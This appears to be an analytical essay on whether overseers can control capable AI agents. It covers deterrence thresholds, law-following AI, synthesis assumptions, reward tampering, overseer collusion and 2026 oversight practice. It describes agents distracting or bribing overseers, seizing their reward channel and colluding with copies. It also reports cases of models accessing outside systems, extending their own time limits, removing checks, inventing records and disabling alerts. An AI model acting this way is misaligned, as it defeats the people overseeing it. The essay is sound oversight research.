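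Adding a rule against breaking vases wouldn't solve the problem. If the boxes contain medical equipment for people who urgently need treatment, nobody will mind a broken vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to those people. Adding penalties for whatever is easy to measure can make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research showing that teachers paid according to test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Likewise, heavy fines for slow service could lead an AI agent to give quick, wrong answers.

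They propose instead that AI systems learn to predict which actions a community would judge wrongful, and count such judgements as losses. They think external penalties such as damages or exclusion would be hard to apply to AI, but that designers could imitate the way people internalise them as guilt and shame.

Suppose the robot gains 8 by going straight through the vase, and loses 50 if the community would condemn this. If it thinks condemnation is 90% likely, it expects to lose 45, so it goes around the vase. In the medical emergency, it might put the probability at 10% and expect to lose only 5, so it would go straight through. The chance of getting caught doesn't affect the calculation, because the loss depends on what people would think if they knew.

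That advantage is easy to lose in training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe the skill as predicting what society will punish, and people rarely punish what they never discover. An agent that learned from records of actual punishments could therefore become careful only around people who complain, like the agent in Holtman's market.

### Obedience that doesn't depend on getting caught

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) has as its main goal that AI agents obey the law whether or not they would be caught breaking it. It proposes designing agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them, especially in government and other high-stakes settings. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and break the law when they think they can get away with it. A henchman may obey many laws, like a drug smuggler who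 keeps to the speed limit, but only because breaking them isn't worth the risk.

The henchman follows the deterrence condition exactly. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the henchman to American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr.'s "bad man", who cares about the law only for its material consequences. They want agents to behave instead like someone who treats the law itself as a reason to act, an attitude the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the internal point of view.

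They see a role for fines and lawsuits but don't think these are enough. Offences by capable, deceptive agents may be hard to detect, and the cause of the harm may be hard to prove. Some companies can't pay, and legal immunity often protects governments. In one of their examples, a prison warden in the United States punishes a prisoner by secretly withholding medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner can't sue it, because it isn't a person, and in a state with strong immunity there may be nobody else to sue. In that case the penalty is zero, so better detection wouldn't add any deterrence.

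The law already relies on more than penalties to control corporations. It grants charters only for lawful purposes, allows courts to dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law, and forbids directors from deliberately causing violations. O'Keefe and colleagues would similarly require anyone who wants to use an AI agent in a high-stakes setting to show first that the agent follows the law. They give priority to the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law rather than insisting on perfect obedience to every law, and they are open to letting agents take some legal risks.

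One obstacle is that current law imposes duties only on persons. O'Keefe (2025) explains in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that telling an AI to follow the law is a bit like telling a cow to do so, because no laws apply to it. The proposal would therefore give AI agents legal duties without giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls this the proposal's central innovation in *The Law-Following AI Framework*.

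Law-following AI would meet part of the need that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield identified. Language models can already read and reason about laws with some reliability, so programmers needn't translate every statute into rules. Courts can settle disputes about what a law means. But the law has gaps too, since many immoral actions are legal, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge.

Understanding the law also doesn't make an agent obey it. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that current training methods can't guarantee that an agent will do what its user intends, so even a law-abiding user may end up with an agent that breaks the law. And an agent that reliably does what its user intends will break the law if the user wants it to.

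Law-following AI therefore still needs a capable overseer, but for a different task. Deterrence requires someone to catch offences for as long as the agent operates, while a licensing scheme requires examiners who can tell a law-following agent from a henchman before anyone uses it. If a crime is worth 10 to the agent's user and the penalty is 100, a henchman obeys whenever it thinks the chance of detection is above 10%, so it passes every test in which it suspects that the examiners are watching. To expose it, the examiners have to convince it that nobody is likely to notice.

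## What if the agent can weaken or win over its overseer?

A henchman that recognises a test can pass it without doing anything to the examiners. A more capable agent might also mislead them, overload them or win them over. This is a logical problem for guarantees of the form "if A, then G", where A is the assumption that the overseer is capable. Such a guarantee is true whenever A is false, even if G is false too, so an agent can satisfy it by making A false.

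### Keeping a promise by breaking its condition

Reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from specifications, has the same problem. The designer writes an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the controller must meet. A program searches for a controller that satisfies "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", whatever the environment does. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match as long as no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise either by winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

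In one of their technical examples, a controller must grant every request at the next step. The designer assumes that the environment makes infinitely many requests, but never repeats one before the controller has granted it. A controller that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because it makes the assumption impossible to meet. After the first request, the environment can either stop making requests, and so make only finitely many, or repeat the request before it has been granted.

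Synthesis tools regularly produce such controllers. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a maze of six cells. The first robot must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. The designer assumes that the second keeps returning to the other two corners, since it could otherwise block the first robot's passage forever. The tool slugs produced a controller that waits for the second robot to leave the lower left corner, drives the first robot in, and keeps it there. Neither robot now does its job, but the controller has met its specification because the designer's assumption no longer holds.

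Bloem and colleagues explain the problem by comparing how specifications rank the possible outcomes. The numbers below show only an order of preference:

| Outcome | Ordinary specification | Cooperative specification |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption and guarantee both hold | 1 | 1 |
| Only the guarantee holds | 1 | 0.75 |
| Only the assumption holds | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither holds | 1 | 0 |

If the assumption is that the overseer is capable, the ordinary ranking treats an agent that disables its overseer and then does harm as no worse than one that works safely under supervision. The cooperative ranking puts disabling the overseer and then doing harm last. But it still prefers an agent that disables its overseer and keeps the guarantee to one that leaves its overseer alone and breaks the guarantee. Designers may want to reverse that order, because an overseer is there partly to catch harms they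 left out of the guarantee.

Majumdar and colleagues repair the specification by adding a requirement they call non-conflictingness. At every point, the environment must still have some way to meet its assumption. For an overseer who is supposed to keep inspecting a chemical plant, the requirement would be

AG EF inspection

which means that on all paths (A), at every step (G), there exists a path (E) on which an inspection eventually happens (F). In the maze, their algorithm produces a controller that lets the second robot through before the first one takes its turn. Finding it is asymptotically no slower than ordinary synthesis for the same kind of specification.

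The requirement is about what remains possible, so nobody can check it from a record of past events. If a log shows no inspections for a month, the inspector may have been lazy or the agent may have made inspection impossible. The requirement is also weak. An agent can meet it while leaving the inspector a one in a million chance of getting in, or while delaying every inspection by ten years. To be useful to overseers, the requirement would need to set a minimum probability of inspection and a deadline.

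Another repair makes the overseer responsible for keeping the assumption true. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) calls an assumption implementable if the environment (here, the overseer) can make it true from every state, whatever the controller (the agent) does. Bloem and colleagues describe a similar condition as rather strong, and it is especially strong when the agent is very capable.

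In the shortcut example, honest work earns 6, a harmful shortcut earns 10, and an overseer who catches 45% of shortcuts deters them. Suppose the agent can give up 0.5 of its reward to distract the overseer, who then catches only 30%. The shortcut now yields 10 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 6.5 on average, so the agent distracts the overseer and takes it. The original threshold of 40% was correct, and the overseer exceeded it when the designers measured. To deter this agent, the overseer must catch more than 35% of shortcuts even when distracted.

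Bloem and colleagues also want controllers to help the environment meet the assumptions made about it. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) develops this idea into a hierarchy of levels of cooperation. Carey and Everitt similarly require the agent to ensure that its human overseer is vigilant. Because assumptions can fail without any interference, Bloem and colleagues want controllers to do their best even then. Their example is a flight control system that guarantees service only for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. If one too many planes arrive, the system shouldn't stop service altogether. Likewise, an agent shouldn't treat an overseer's illness as permission to do harm.

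### Why an advanced agent might take over its own reward

The controller in the maze breaks its assumption because its specification doesn't forbid this. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would have a positive reason to interfere with how its reward is provided. The agent learns about its goal from observations such as rewards, and no observation can rule out that the reward itself is the goal.

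In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that says how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number and gives it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards fit two explanations equally well: its reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera films. To find out which, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives the number on the paper, so it concludes that its reward is the number the camera films. Its best plan is now to control the camera's view and stop anyone from interfering.

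The box is never wrong, so this argument applies even to a perfect judge. Michael Cohen set out its six premises in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
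3. It doesn't start out convinced that the box is a vastly more plausible source of reward than the camera.
4. Testing is cheap.
5. Some series of actions would give the agent lasting control over its reward. Cohen thinks this would require taking over the world, because people would otherwise shut the agent down.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents at any game that it is possible to win. The opponents here are people, who want to use energy to grow food, for example, while the agent wants all of it to protect its reward.

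Whether a test is worthwhile depends on how long the agent expects to benefit. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, a controlled camera would earn 1, and the test costs one step's reward. If the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of w and has T steps left, the test pays when

0.4 × w × T > 0.6, that is, when T > 1.5 / w

The agent needs more than 150 steps if w is 1%, and more than 1.5 billion if w is one in a billion. This assumes that nobody stops the agent once it starts to tamper, so the argument also depends on the premises about taking control and defeating people.

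Cohen expects the argument to fail for a chess program. The idea that reward comes from winning at chess is far simpler than the idea that it comes from a computer on Earth simulating a chess game, so the program would never test the second. He is interested in whether training could make other agents equally single-minded, but doesn't claim to know how.

Alex Turner has made a more general objection, that reward is not the optimization target. Training selects agents that happen to score well, but the agents need not know they are being selected, just as dogs need not know that a breeder is selecting them. Cohen replies that some agents must work out their goals while in use. For example, an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what to do. It can tamper with that observation, whether or not anyone calls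 it reward. Cohen also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

This is a good reply for agents that keep learning new goals, but a weaker one for agents whose goals training has already settled. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people explicitly aim to do so. Cohen says that evolution is slow and can't prepare people for things that don't exist yet, such as sperm banks, while a training algorithm can test an agent in imagined situations. The six premises don't establish whether training will therefore produce agents that pursue reward itself, which is an empirical question.

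Designers can also try to make one of the premises false. An agent that cares only about the next hour gains little from a test and has too little time to take over the world. Cohen warns that it might try to stop the clock that ends its hour, so the safe limit depends on how long that would take. He suggests also isolating the agent physically. The agent and a human operator work in a sealed room, and the agent cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. It might flatter the operator, but it has no reason to seek power outside the room.

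*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) develops such a design and identifies a weakness in it. The agent might believe that its reward is whatever number the computer ends up storing. It could then try to trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that changes that number. The paper argues that a suitable choice of models and prior would probably rule out this belief eventually.

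### Why no wall separates agent and overseer

Protecting the camera may not be enough. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a real agent has no fixed channels like those in a formal model. Its actions may therefore reach the camera, the stop button or the overseer's brain by a route that the model leaves out.

A real agent is also smaller than its environment, so it can't store a complete model of the world, let alone one of every possible world. Its hypotheses therefore don't include the true world, which undermines any guarantee that assumes they do, such as Cohen and Hutter's safety result for an agent with a mentor.

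The environment may contain copies of the agent. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether a robot should act as though its decisions also control what another robot with the same code and the same experiences does. If a company uses a copy of an agent to oversee it, the agent may reason that the copy would make the same choice it does, and the two could then collude without exchanging messages.

A proof that assumes the agent is contained gives no evidence that the containment will hold. Containment may still be possible, since engineers routinely contain dangerous things in the physical world.

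### Who oversees the overseer?

People who can't restrain a far more capable agent might use another AI to do it, but then Ofer's worry applies again, since the helper may need an overseer too. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen argues that adding layers of oversight doesn't help, because the most capable agent can offer every overseer a share in the takeover just for keeping quiet.

Suppose an AI overseer expects a reward of 0.6 per step for reporting honestly. If it joins the agent's takeover, it expects 1 per step if the takeover succeeds and nothing if it fails. It will accept the agent's offer to join if it thinks the takeover has more than a 60% chance of success. Each additional overseer with the same rewards would make the same calculation.

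Cohen doesn't think competition between the AIs would solve this. Two equally capable agents could cooperate on a defence against comets, for example, because it would protect both their rewards. Designers could reward one agent for thwarting the other, but he considers this unstable because, if both work by advising people, the one that wins their trust gains a decisive advantage.

His argument is convincing for overseers that maximise their own long-term reward, but an overseer that cares only about the next hour would not be swayed by a promise of endless reward. An overseer also needs a reason to believe the offer. If it can't understand a more capable agent's plans, it can't tell whether the agent will keep its promise after the takeover.

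Formal proofs have a regress too. An overseer might want to trust everything that a more capable system proves, without checking each proof. Demski and Garrabrant explain the obstacle with Löb's theorem. Writing □P for "P is provable", the theorem says

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if a reasoner can prove that P is true if P is provable by it, then it can prove P. Suppose an overseer could prove in advance that everything the stronger system proves is true. The stronger system can prove whatever the overseer can, so the overseer would have proved that its own proofs are always right. It could then prove any P, including "this dangerous agent is safe". A consistent overseer therefore can't trust in advance everything the stronger system proves. It can still check a particular proof line by line, even one it couldn't have found itself.

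### Many overseers, small steps and shared control

One possible solution is to use many weak overseers. If each of 20 overseers independently has a 10% chance of noticing a harmful plan, at least one notices it 88% of the time. But the agent can look for a plan that all 20 miss for the same reason. If it finds such a plan 30% of the time, the detection rate drops to about 61%.

Engels and colleagues studied chains in which each system checks a slightly more capable one. For such a chain to work, each check must finish before the new system can influence its checker. If a treacherous system passes, it becomes the overseer of the next one.

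Designers could also divide control so that no agent can cause harm alone. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, work out when this is possible. They call an agent responsible for a harm if, at some point before it happened, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A system has k-oversight if each possible harm has at least k agents responsible for it.

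Their example has three lakes and six factories. Each factory must dump its waste into one of two lakes, four factories can reach each lake, and the fish in a lake die if all four use it. One AI agent, Pink, decides for the first three factories, and another, Purple, for the other three. Pink can put one load in each lake. Purple can add at most two loads to any lake, so no lake receives more than three and the fish survive. Purple can protect the fish in the same way, so the system has 2-oversight.

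Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some division of control gives k-oversight, a division among just k agents does too. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division if one exists. Safety therefore depends less on the number of agents than on which decisions each one controls. According to Mohsen and Naumov, (k + 1)-oversight defends against k colluding rogue agents. At least one of the agents able to prevent the harm is then honest, but that agent must also recognise its chance and take it.

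The theorem doesn't guarantee that such opportunities exist. In a smaller example with three factories, where two loads kill a lake's fish, no division of control gives 2-oversight. The model also fixes who controls each decision. Pink can't take over Purple's factories or persuade Purple that a polluted lake is clean. Peer oversight is a useful defence against error and betrayal, but it depends on the honest agent staying independent.

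### Is containment undecidable?

Some researchers think no overseer could succeed, however it is organised. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) bases this claim on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

Suppose there were a program, Harm(R, D), that always determined correctly whether running program R on input D would harm people. For any program T and input I, one could then write a new program:

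HaltHarm(T, I): run T on I, then harm people

Running T on its own is harmless, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops. Using Harm to check HaltHarm would therefore solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, and they conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it act.

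The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must classify every program correctly. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is itself pessimistic about confining powerful AI, notes that the result holds only for arbitrary programs. An overseer can block whatever it can't verify. For example, a checker could simulate each program for up to a million steps, approve those that finish without doing harm, and block the rest. If the simulation is accurate, this checker always gives an answer and never approves a harmful program. Its only mistakes are blocking harmless programs, such as HaltHarm when T runs forever, or a harmless program that needs two million steps.

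Designers can also build systems that are easy to verify. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that the alignment of an arbitrary AI model is undecidable, but point out that designers can build infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They would also require every system to halt. This approach requires a function that correctly identifies acceptable outputs, and defining one may be harder than avoiding the halting problem.

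Engineers already verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those for train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this point and argue that such verification won't work for a superintelligence, which needs a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change.

That is a serious objection to verifying the whole agent, but an overseer may only need to verify what the agent is allowed to do. An agent running a chemical plant can use any program to choose valve settings if a small, verified component rejects every setting outside a safe range. The proof then shows that the valves stay within that range, but it doesn't rule out the agent persuading an engineer to widen it.

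## How close do today's overseers come to what the models assume?

A proof can simply assume an overseer, but in practice several groups share the job. AI companies monitor their own agents with software, users watch the agents they use, outside evaluators check the companies, and governments make rules for all of them. Any of these groups can see too little, judge poorly, act too slowly, act in bad faith, or be too easily influenced by the agent.

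### What the monitors see

Company monitors often read transcripts, the records of what an agent did. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected to the internet.

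Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

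Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the search. A search that misses one incident in five would still find all four 41% of the time, and one that misses half would find all four 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it ran the search, so they may have been easier to find than an incident of an unfamiliar kind.

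OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures can take a long time to appear. If an agent misbehaves once in a million tasks and the monitor catches half the cases, OpenAI would have to watch about six million tasks for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

A monitor also has to be running. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters were missing from contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026.

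Researchers have started to look for such holes. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October, it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, which a METR employee carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. The companies can now fix these, but a capable agent may have more than three weeks to find others.

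Other monitors examine a model's internal activity instead of its words and actions, which could help with Christiano's problem of informed oversight. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this in production, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

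### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Seeing the evidence is only useful to an overseer who can interpret it. Anthropic has published assessments of the danger from its own models since October 2025. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as very low, but not fully negligible. By August 2026, the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low".

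Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the August estimate with several claims. Two of them are that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere without Anthropic's knowledge, and that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in this way. Anthropic is therefore more confident that it hasn't built such a model than that it could prevent one from causing a catastrophe.

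Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

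The reason for their agreement matters because capabilities are growing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent is misaligned, a 1% chance that such an agent could cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and a 50% chance that its overseers would fail to stop it. The total risk is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05%

If the agent becomes capable enough to raise the second figure to 50%, the total rises to 2.5%. To bring it back to 0.05%, the overseers would have to fail only 1% of the time instead of 50%. An estimate that depends on weak agents is therefore little evidence of whether the overseers could handle strong ones.

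METR has also examined the catastrophic risk from AI automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

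Holtman's power limit triggers when one number exceeds another, so nobody has to judge whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's threshold evidently does require judgment, and evaluators with extensive non-public data could not determine whether it had been crossed. A rule to take precautions once the threshold is crossed is therefore limited by how well people interpret it.

Another reason tests of a model's behaviour are difficult to interpret is that models increasingly recognise them. OpenAI notes that a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the tests respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it knows that somebody is watching. OpenAI suspects that models' beliefs about a test's purpose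 partly explain the gap. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests are somewhat informative, but an overseer can't assume that they always err in the same direction.

Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, pointed out that an agent consists of a model and the software around it, and that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports her warning that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss this. Experiments by Engels and colleagues showed that judging agents also gets harder as they become more capable relative to their overseers.

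### When a pause button comes too late

Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they distinguish three ways to oversee an agent. Users can steer it beforehand by setting its task and permissions, monitor it as it works, or audit the results afterwards. They argue that a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

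One of their examples resembles Holtman's time limit. Sakana AI built a system called the AI Scientist to automate research, and let users limit how long each experiment could run. When experiments ran over in testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The AI Scientist had nothing like Holtman's planning world to remove its reason for doing this.

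Checking every action is rarely possible. Passi and Singh observe that an agent loses much of its value if users have to review everything it does. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check one. The person can check 120 actions an hour, or 12%. If those are chosen at random, the person can expect to catch at most 12% of the harmful actions, far below the 40% that deters the agent in the shortcut example. If a filter instead picks out 100 actions that include 90% of the harmful ones, the same person can check all 100 and catch up to 90%.

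Reviewing flagged actions only works if the reviewer stays alert. Passi and Singh warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. A reviewer who gets 100 flagged actions an hour, 99 of them harmless, may start to approve them without reading. Passi and Singh also found that companies often make users responsible for oversight without giving them the authority or resources for it, so users take the blame for failures they couldn't have prevented. Passi and Singh want builders to make agents easier to inspect and steer, and employers to provide the time, training and authority to intervene.

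*Keeping an Eye on AI* separates real-time oversight from two slower kinds. In real time, for example, a radiologist can correct an AI system's error in one patient's report. More slowly, a developer can notice over weeks that the system is getting worse and retrain it, or a compliance officer can use patient reports to order retraining. The slower kinds prevent only later harms, so they suit the low-stakes condition in the debate safety case but don't protect against a trap.

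Emergency controls can't undo everything an agent has done. A stop button prevents further actions, and a rollback restores an earlier state, for example by recovering a file that the agent deleted. Neither can take back a password that the agent has sent to a stranger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, and their overseers did not prevent it.

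The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's approach suits agents poorly, since companies build them to work largely without people. Many agents may not count as high-risk. Regulators also check systems only occasionally, so they lack the means to intervene in what an agent is doing. European lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

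### Who may redact, delay or veto?

A company that sees a danger in its product may prefer not to disclose it. Outside evaluators can make this harder if the company lets them see enough and publish what they find. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

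Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. As NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains, six of them have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ mainly in how much control the company keeps over publication:

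| Evaluators | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic's second tier | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact, and evaluators may challenge this publicly |
| Anthropic's third tier, METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |
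| OpenAI's assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Within an agreed scope | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays |

These terms are better than some earlier ones. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it made no redactions and METR kept its conclusions. Under these terms, though, Anthropic still decides what falls into the categories it may redact, so a lot depends on how it uses this power.

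In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted material. But it said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

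Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risks METR worries about. He also said that the project was separate from the new arrangement for embedded evaluators. His reason is plausible, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same one. Public challenges to redactions help most when evaluators can at least describe what kind of evidence is missing.

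The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that any of this amounts to a real check, objecting that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have the government's authority.

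The most serious of these objections is that the company can end its overseer's access. This reverses the deterrence condition, because the company can now penalise the overseer. METR's record is some evidence against this worry, since METR publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May and got much more access in October. But none of METR's published reviews concluded that the risk was too high to continue, so its independence hasn't been tested in the hardest case. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate, and it plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Having governments appoint evaluators would also answer experts' complaint, reported by Reuters in the NDTV story, that AI companies choose their own reviewers.

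### What the law can require

Three American states have passed laws requiring large developers to tell the public and regulators more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), these developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

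A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits, which begin in 2028, could make outside scrutiny depend less on a company's goodwill, since a developer that disliked its auditor's findings would still need an audit the next year.

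The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue, so by the deterrence condition it can deter only violations from which the developer gains very little. Bad publicity and lawsuits may cost a company much more, and both are more likely when companies have to report incidents. The laws therefore probably add more to what overseers can see than to their power to punish.

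The federal government has shown it can stop a release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

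In the formal models' terms, the government is an operator with a working stop button and an unknown policy for pressing it. The Information reported in early November that officials would not disclose how the government's AI testing framework works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Such an overseer may prevent some harms, but nobody outside the government can calculate which ones, and companies can't tell what they have to do to satisfy it.

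A federal law could settle the rules or weaken existing ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden a significant part of state law. He thought the bill was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Another critic, Nathan Calvin, said it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block an AI system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin's wider criticism of the company by pointing to costly steps it had taken for safety. He also noted that in June he had publicly called for the government to have the power to block releases.

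### Can the agents affect their overseers?

An agent can weaken its overseers without planning to. OpenAI describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent mistakenly took this to cover monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. Unlike the agent in the shortcut example, this one gave up nothing to distract its overseers.

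Other cases involve the records that overseers rely on. OpenAI gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to find situations in which a model misbehaves. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and replacing lost records with invented ones without telling the user. These failures show that a formal model of oversight can't treat the log as a fixed and truthful observation, although they were deliberately provoked and so don't indicate how often they happen in normal use. METR argued in October that developers should protect their tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

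Overseers also depend on the systems they oversee. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that might have contained misconduct by Claude, and Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. People could hardly have reviewed the transcripts instead, since at one minute each they would have taken a full-time reviewer about 77 years. But if the reviewing copy shares a blind spot with the copy under review, or cooperates with it as Demski and Garrabrant's identical robots might, reading more transcripts won't help. Claude did flag the four known incidents, which is some evidence that it wasn't protecting other copies. Planting more examples of misconduct and having a different developer's model review the same transcripts would test this better.

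### Are overseers catching up?

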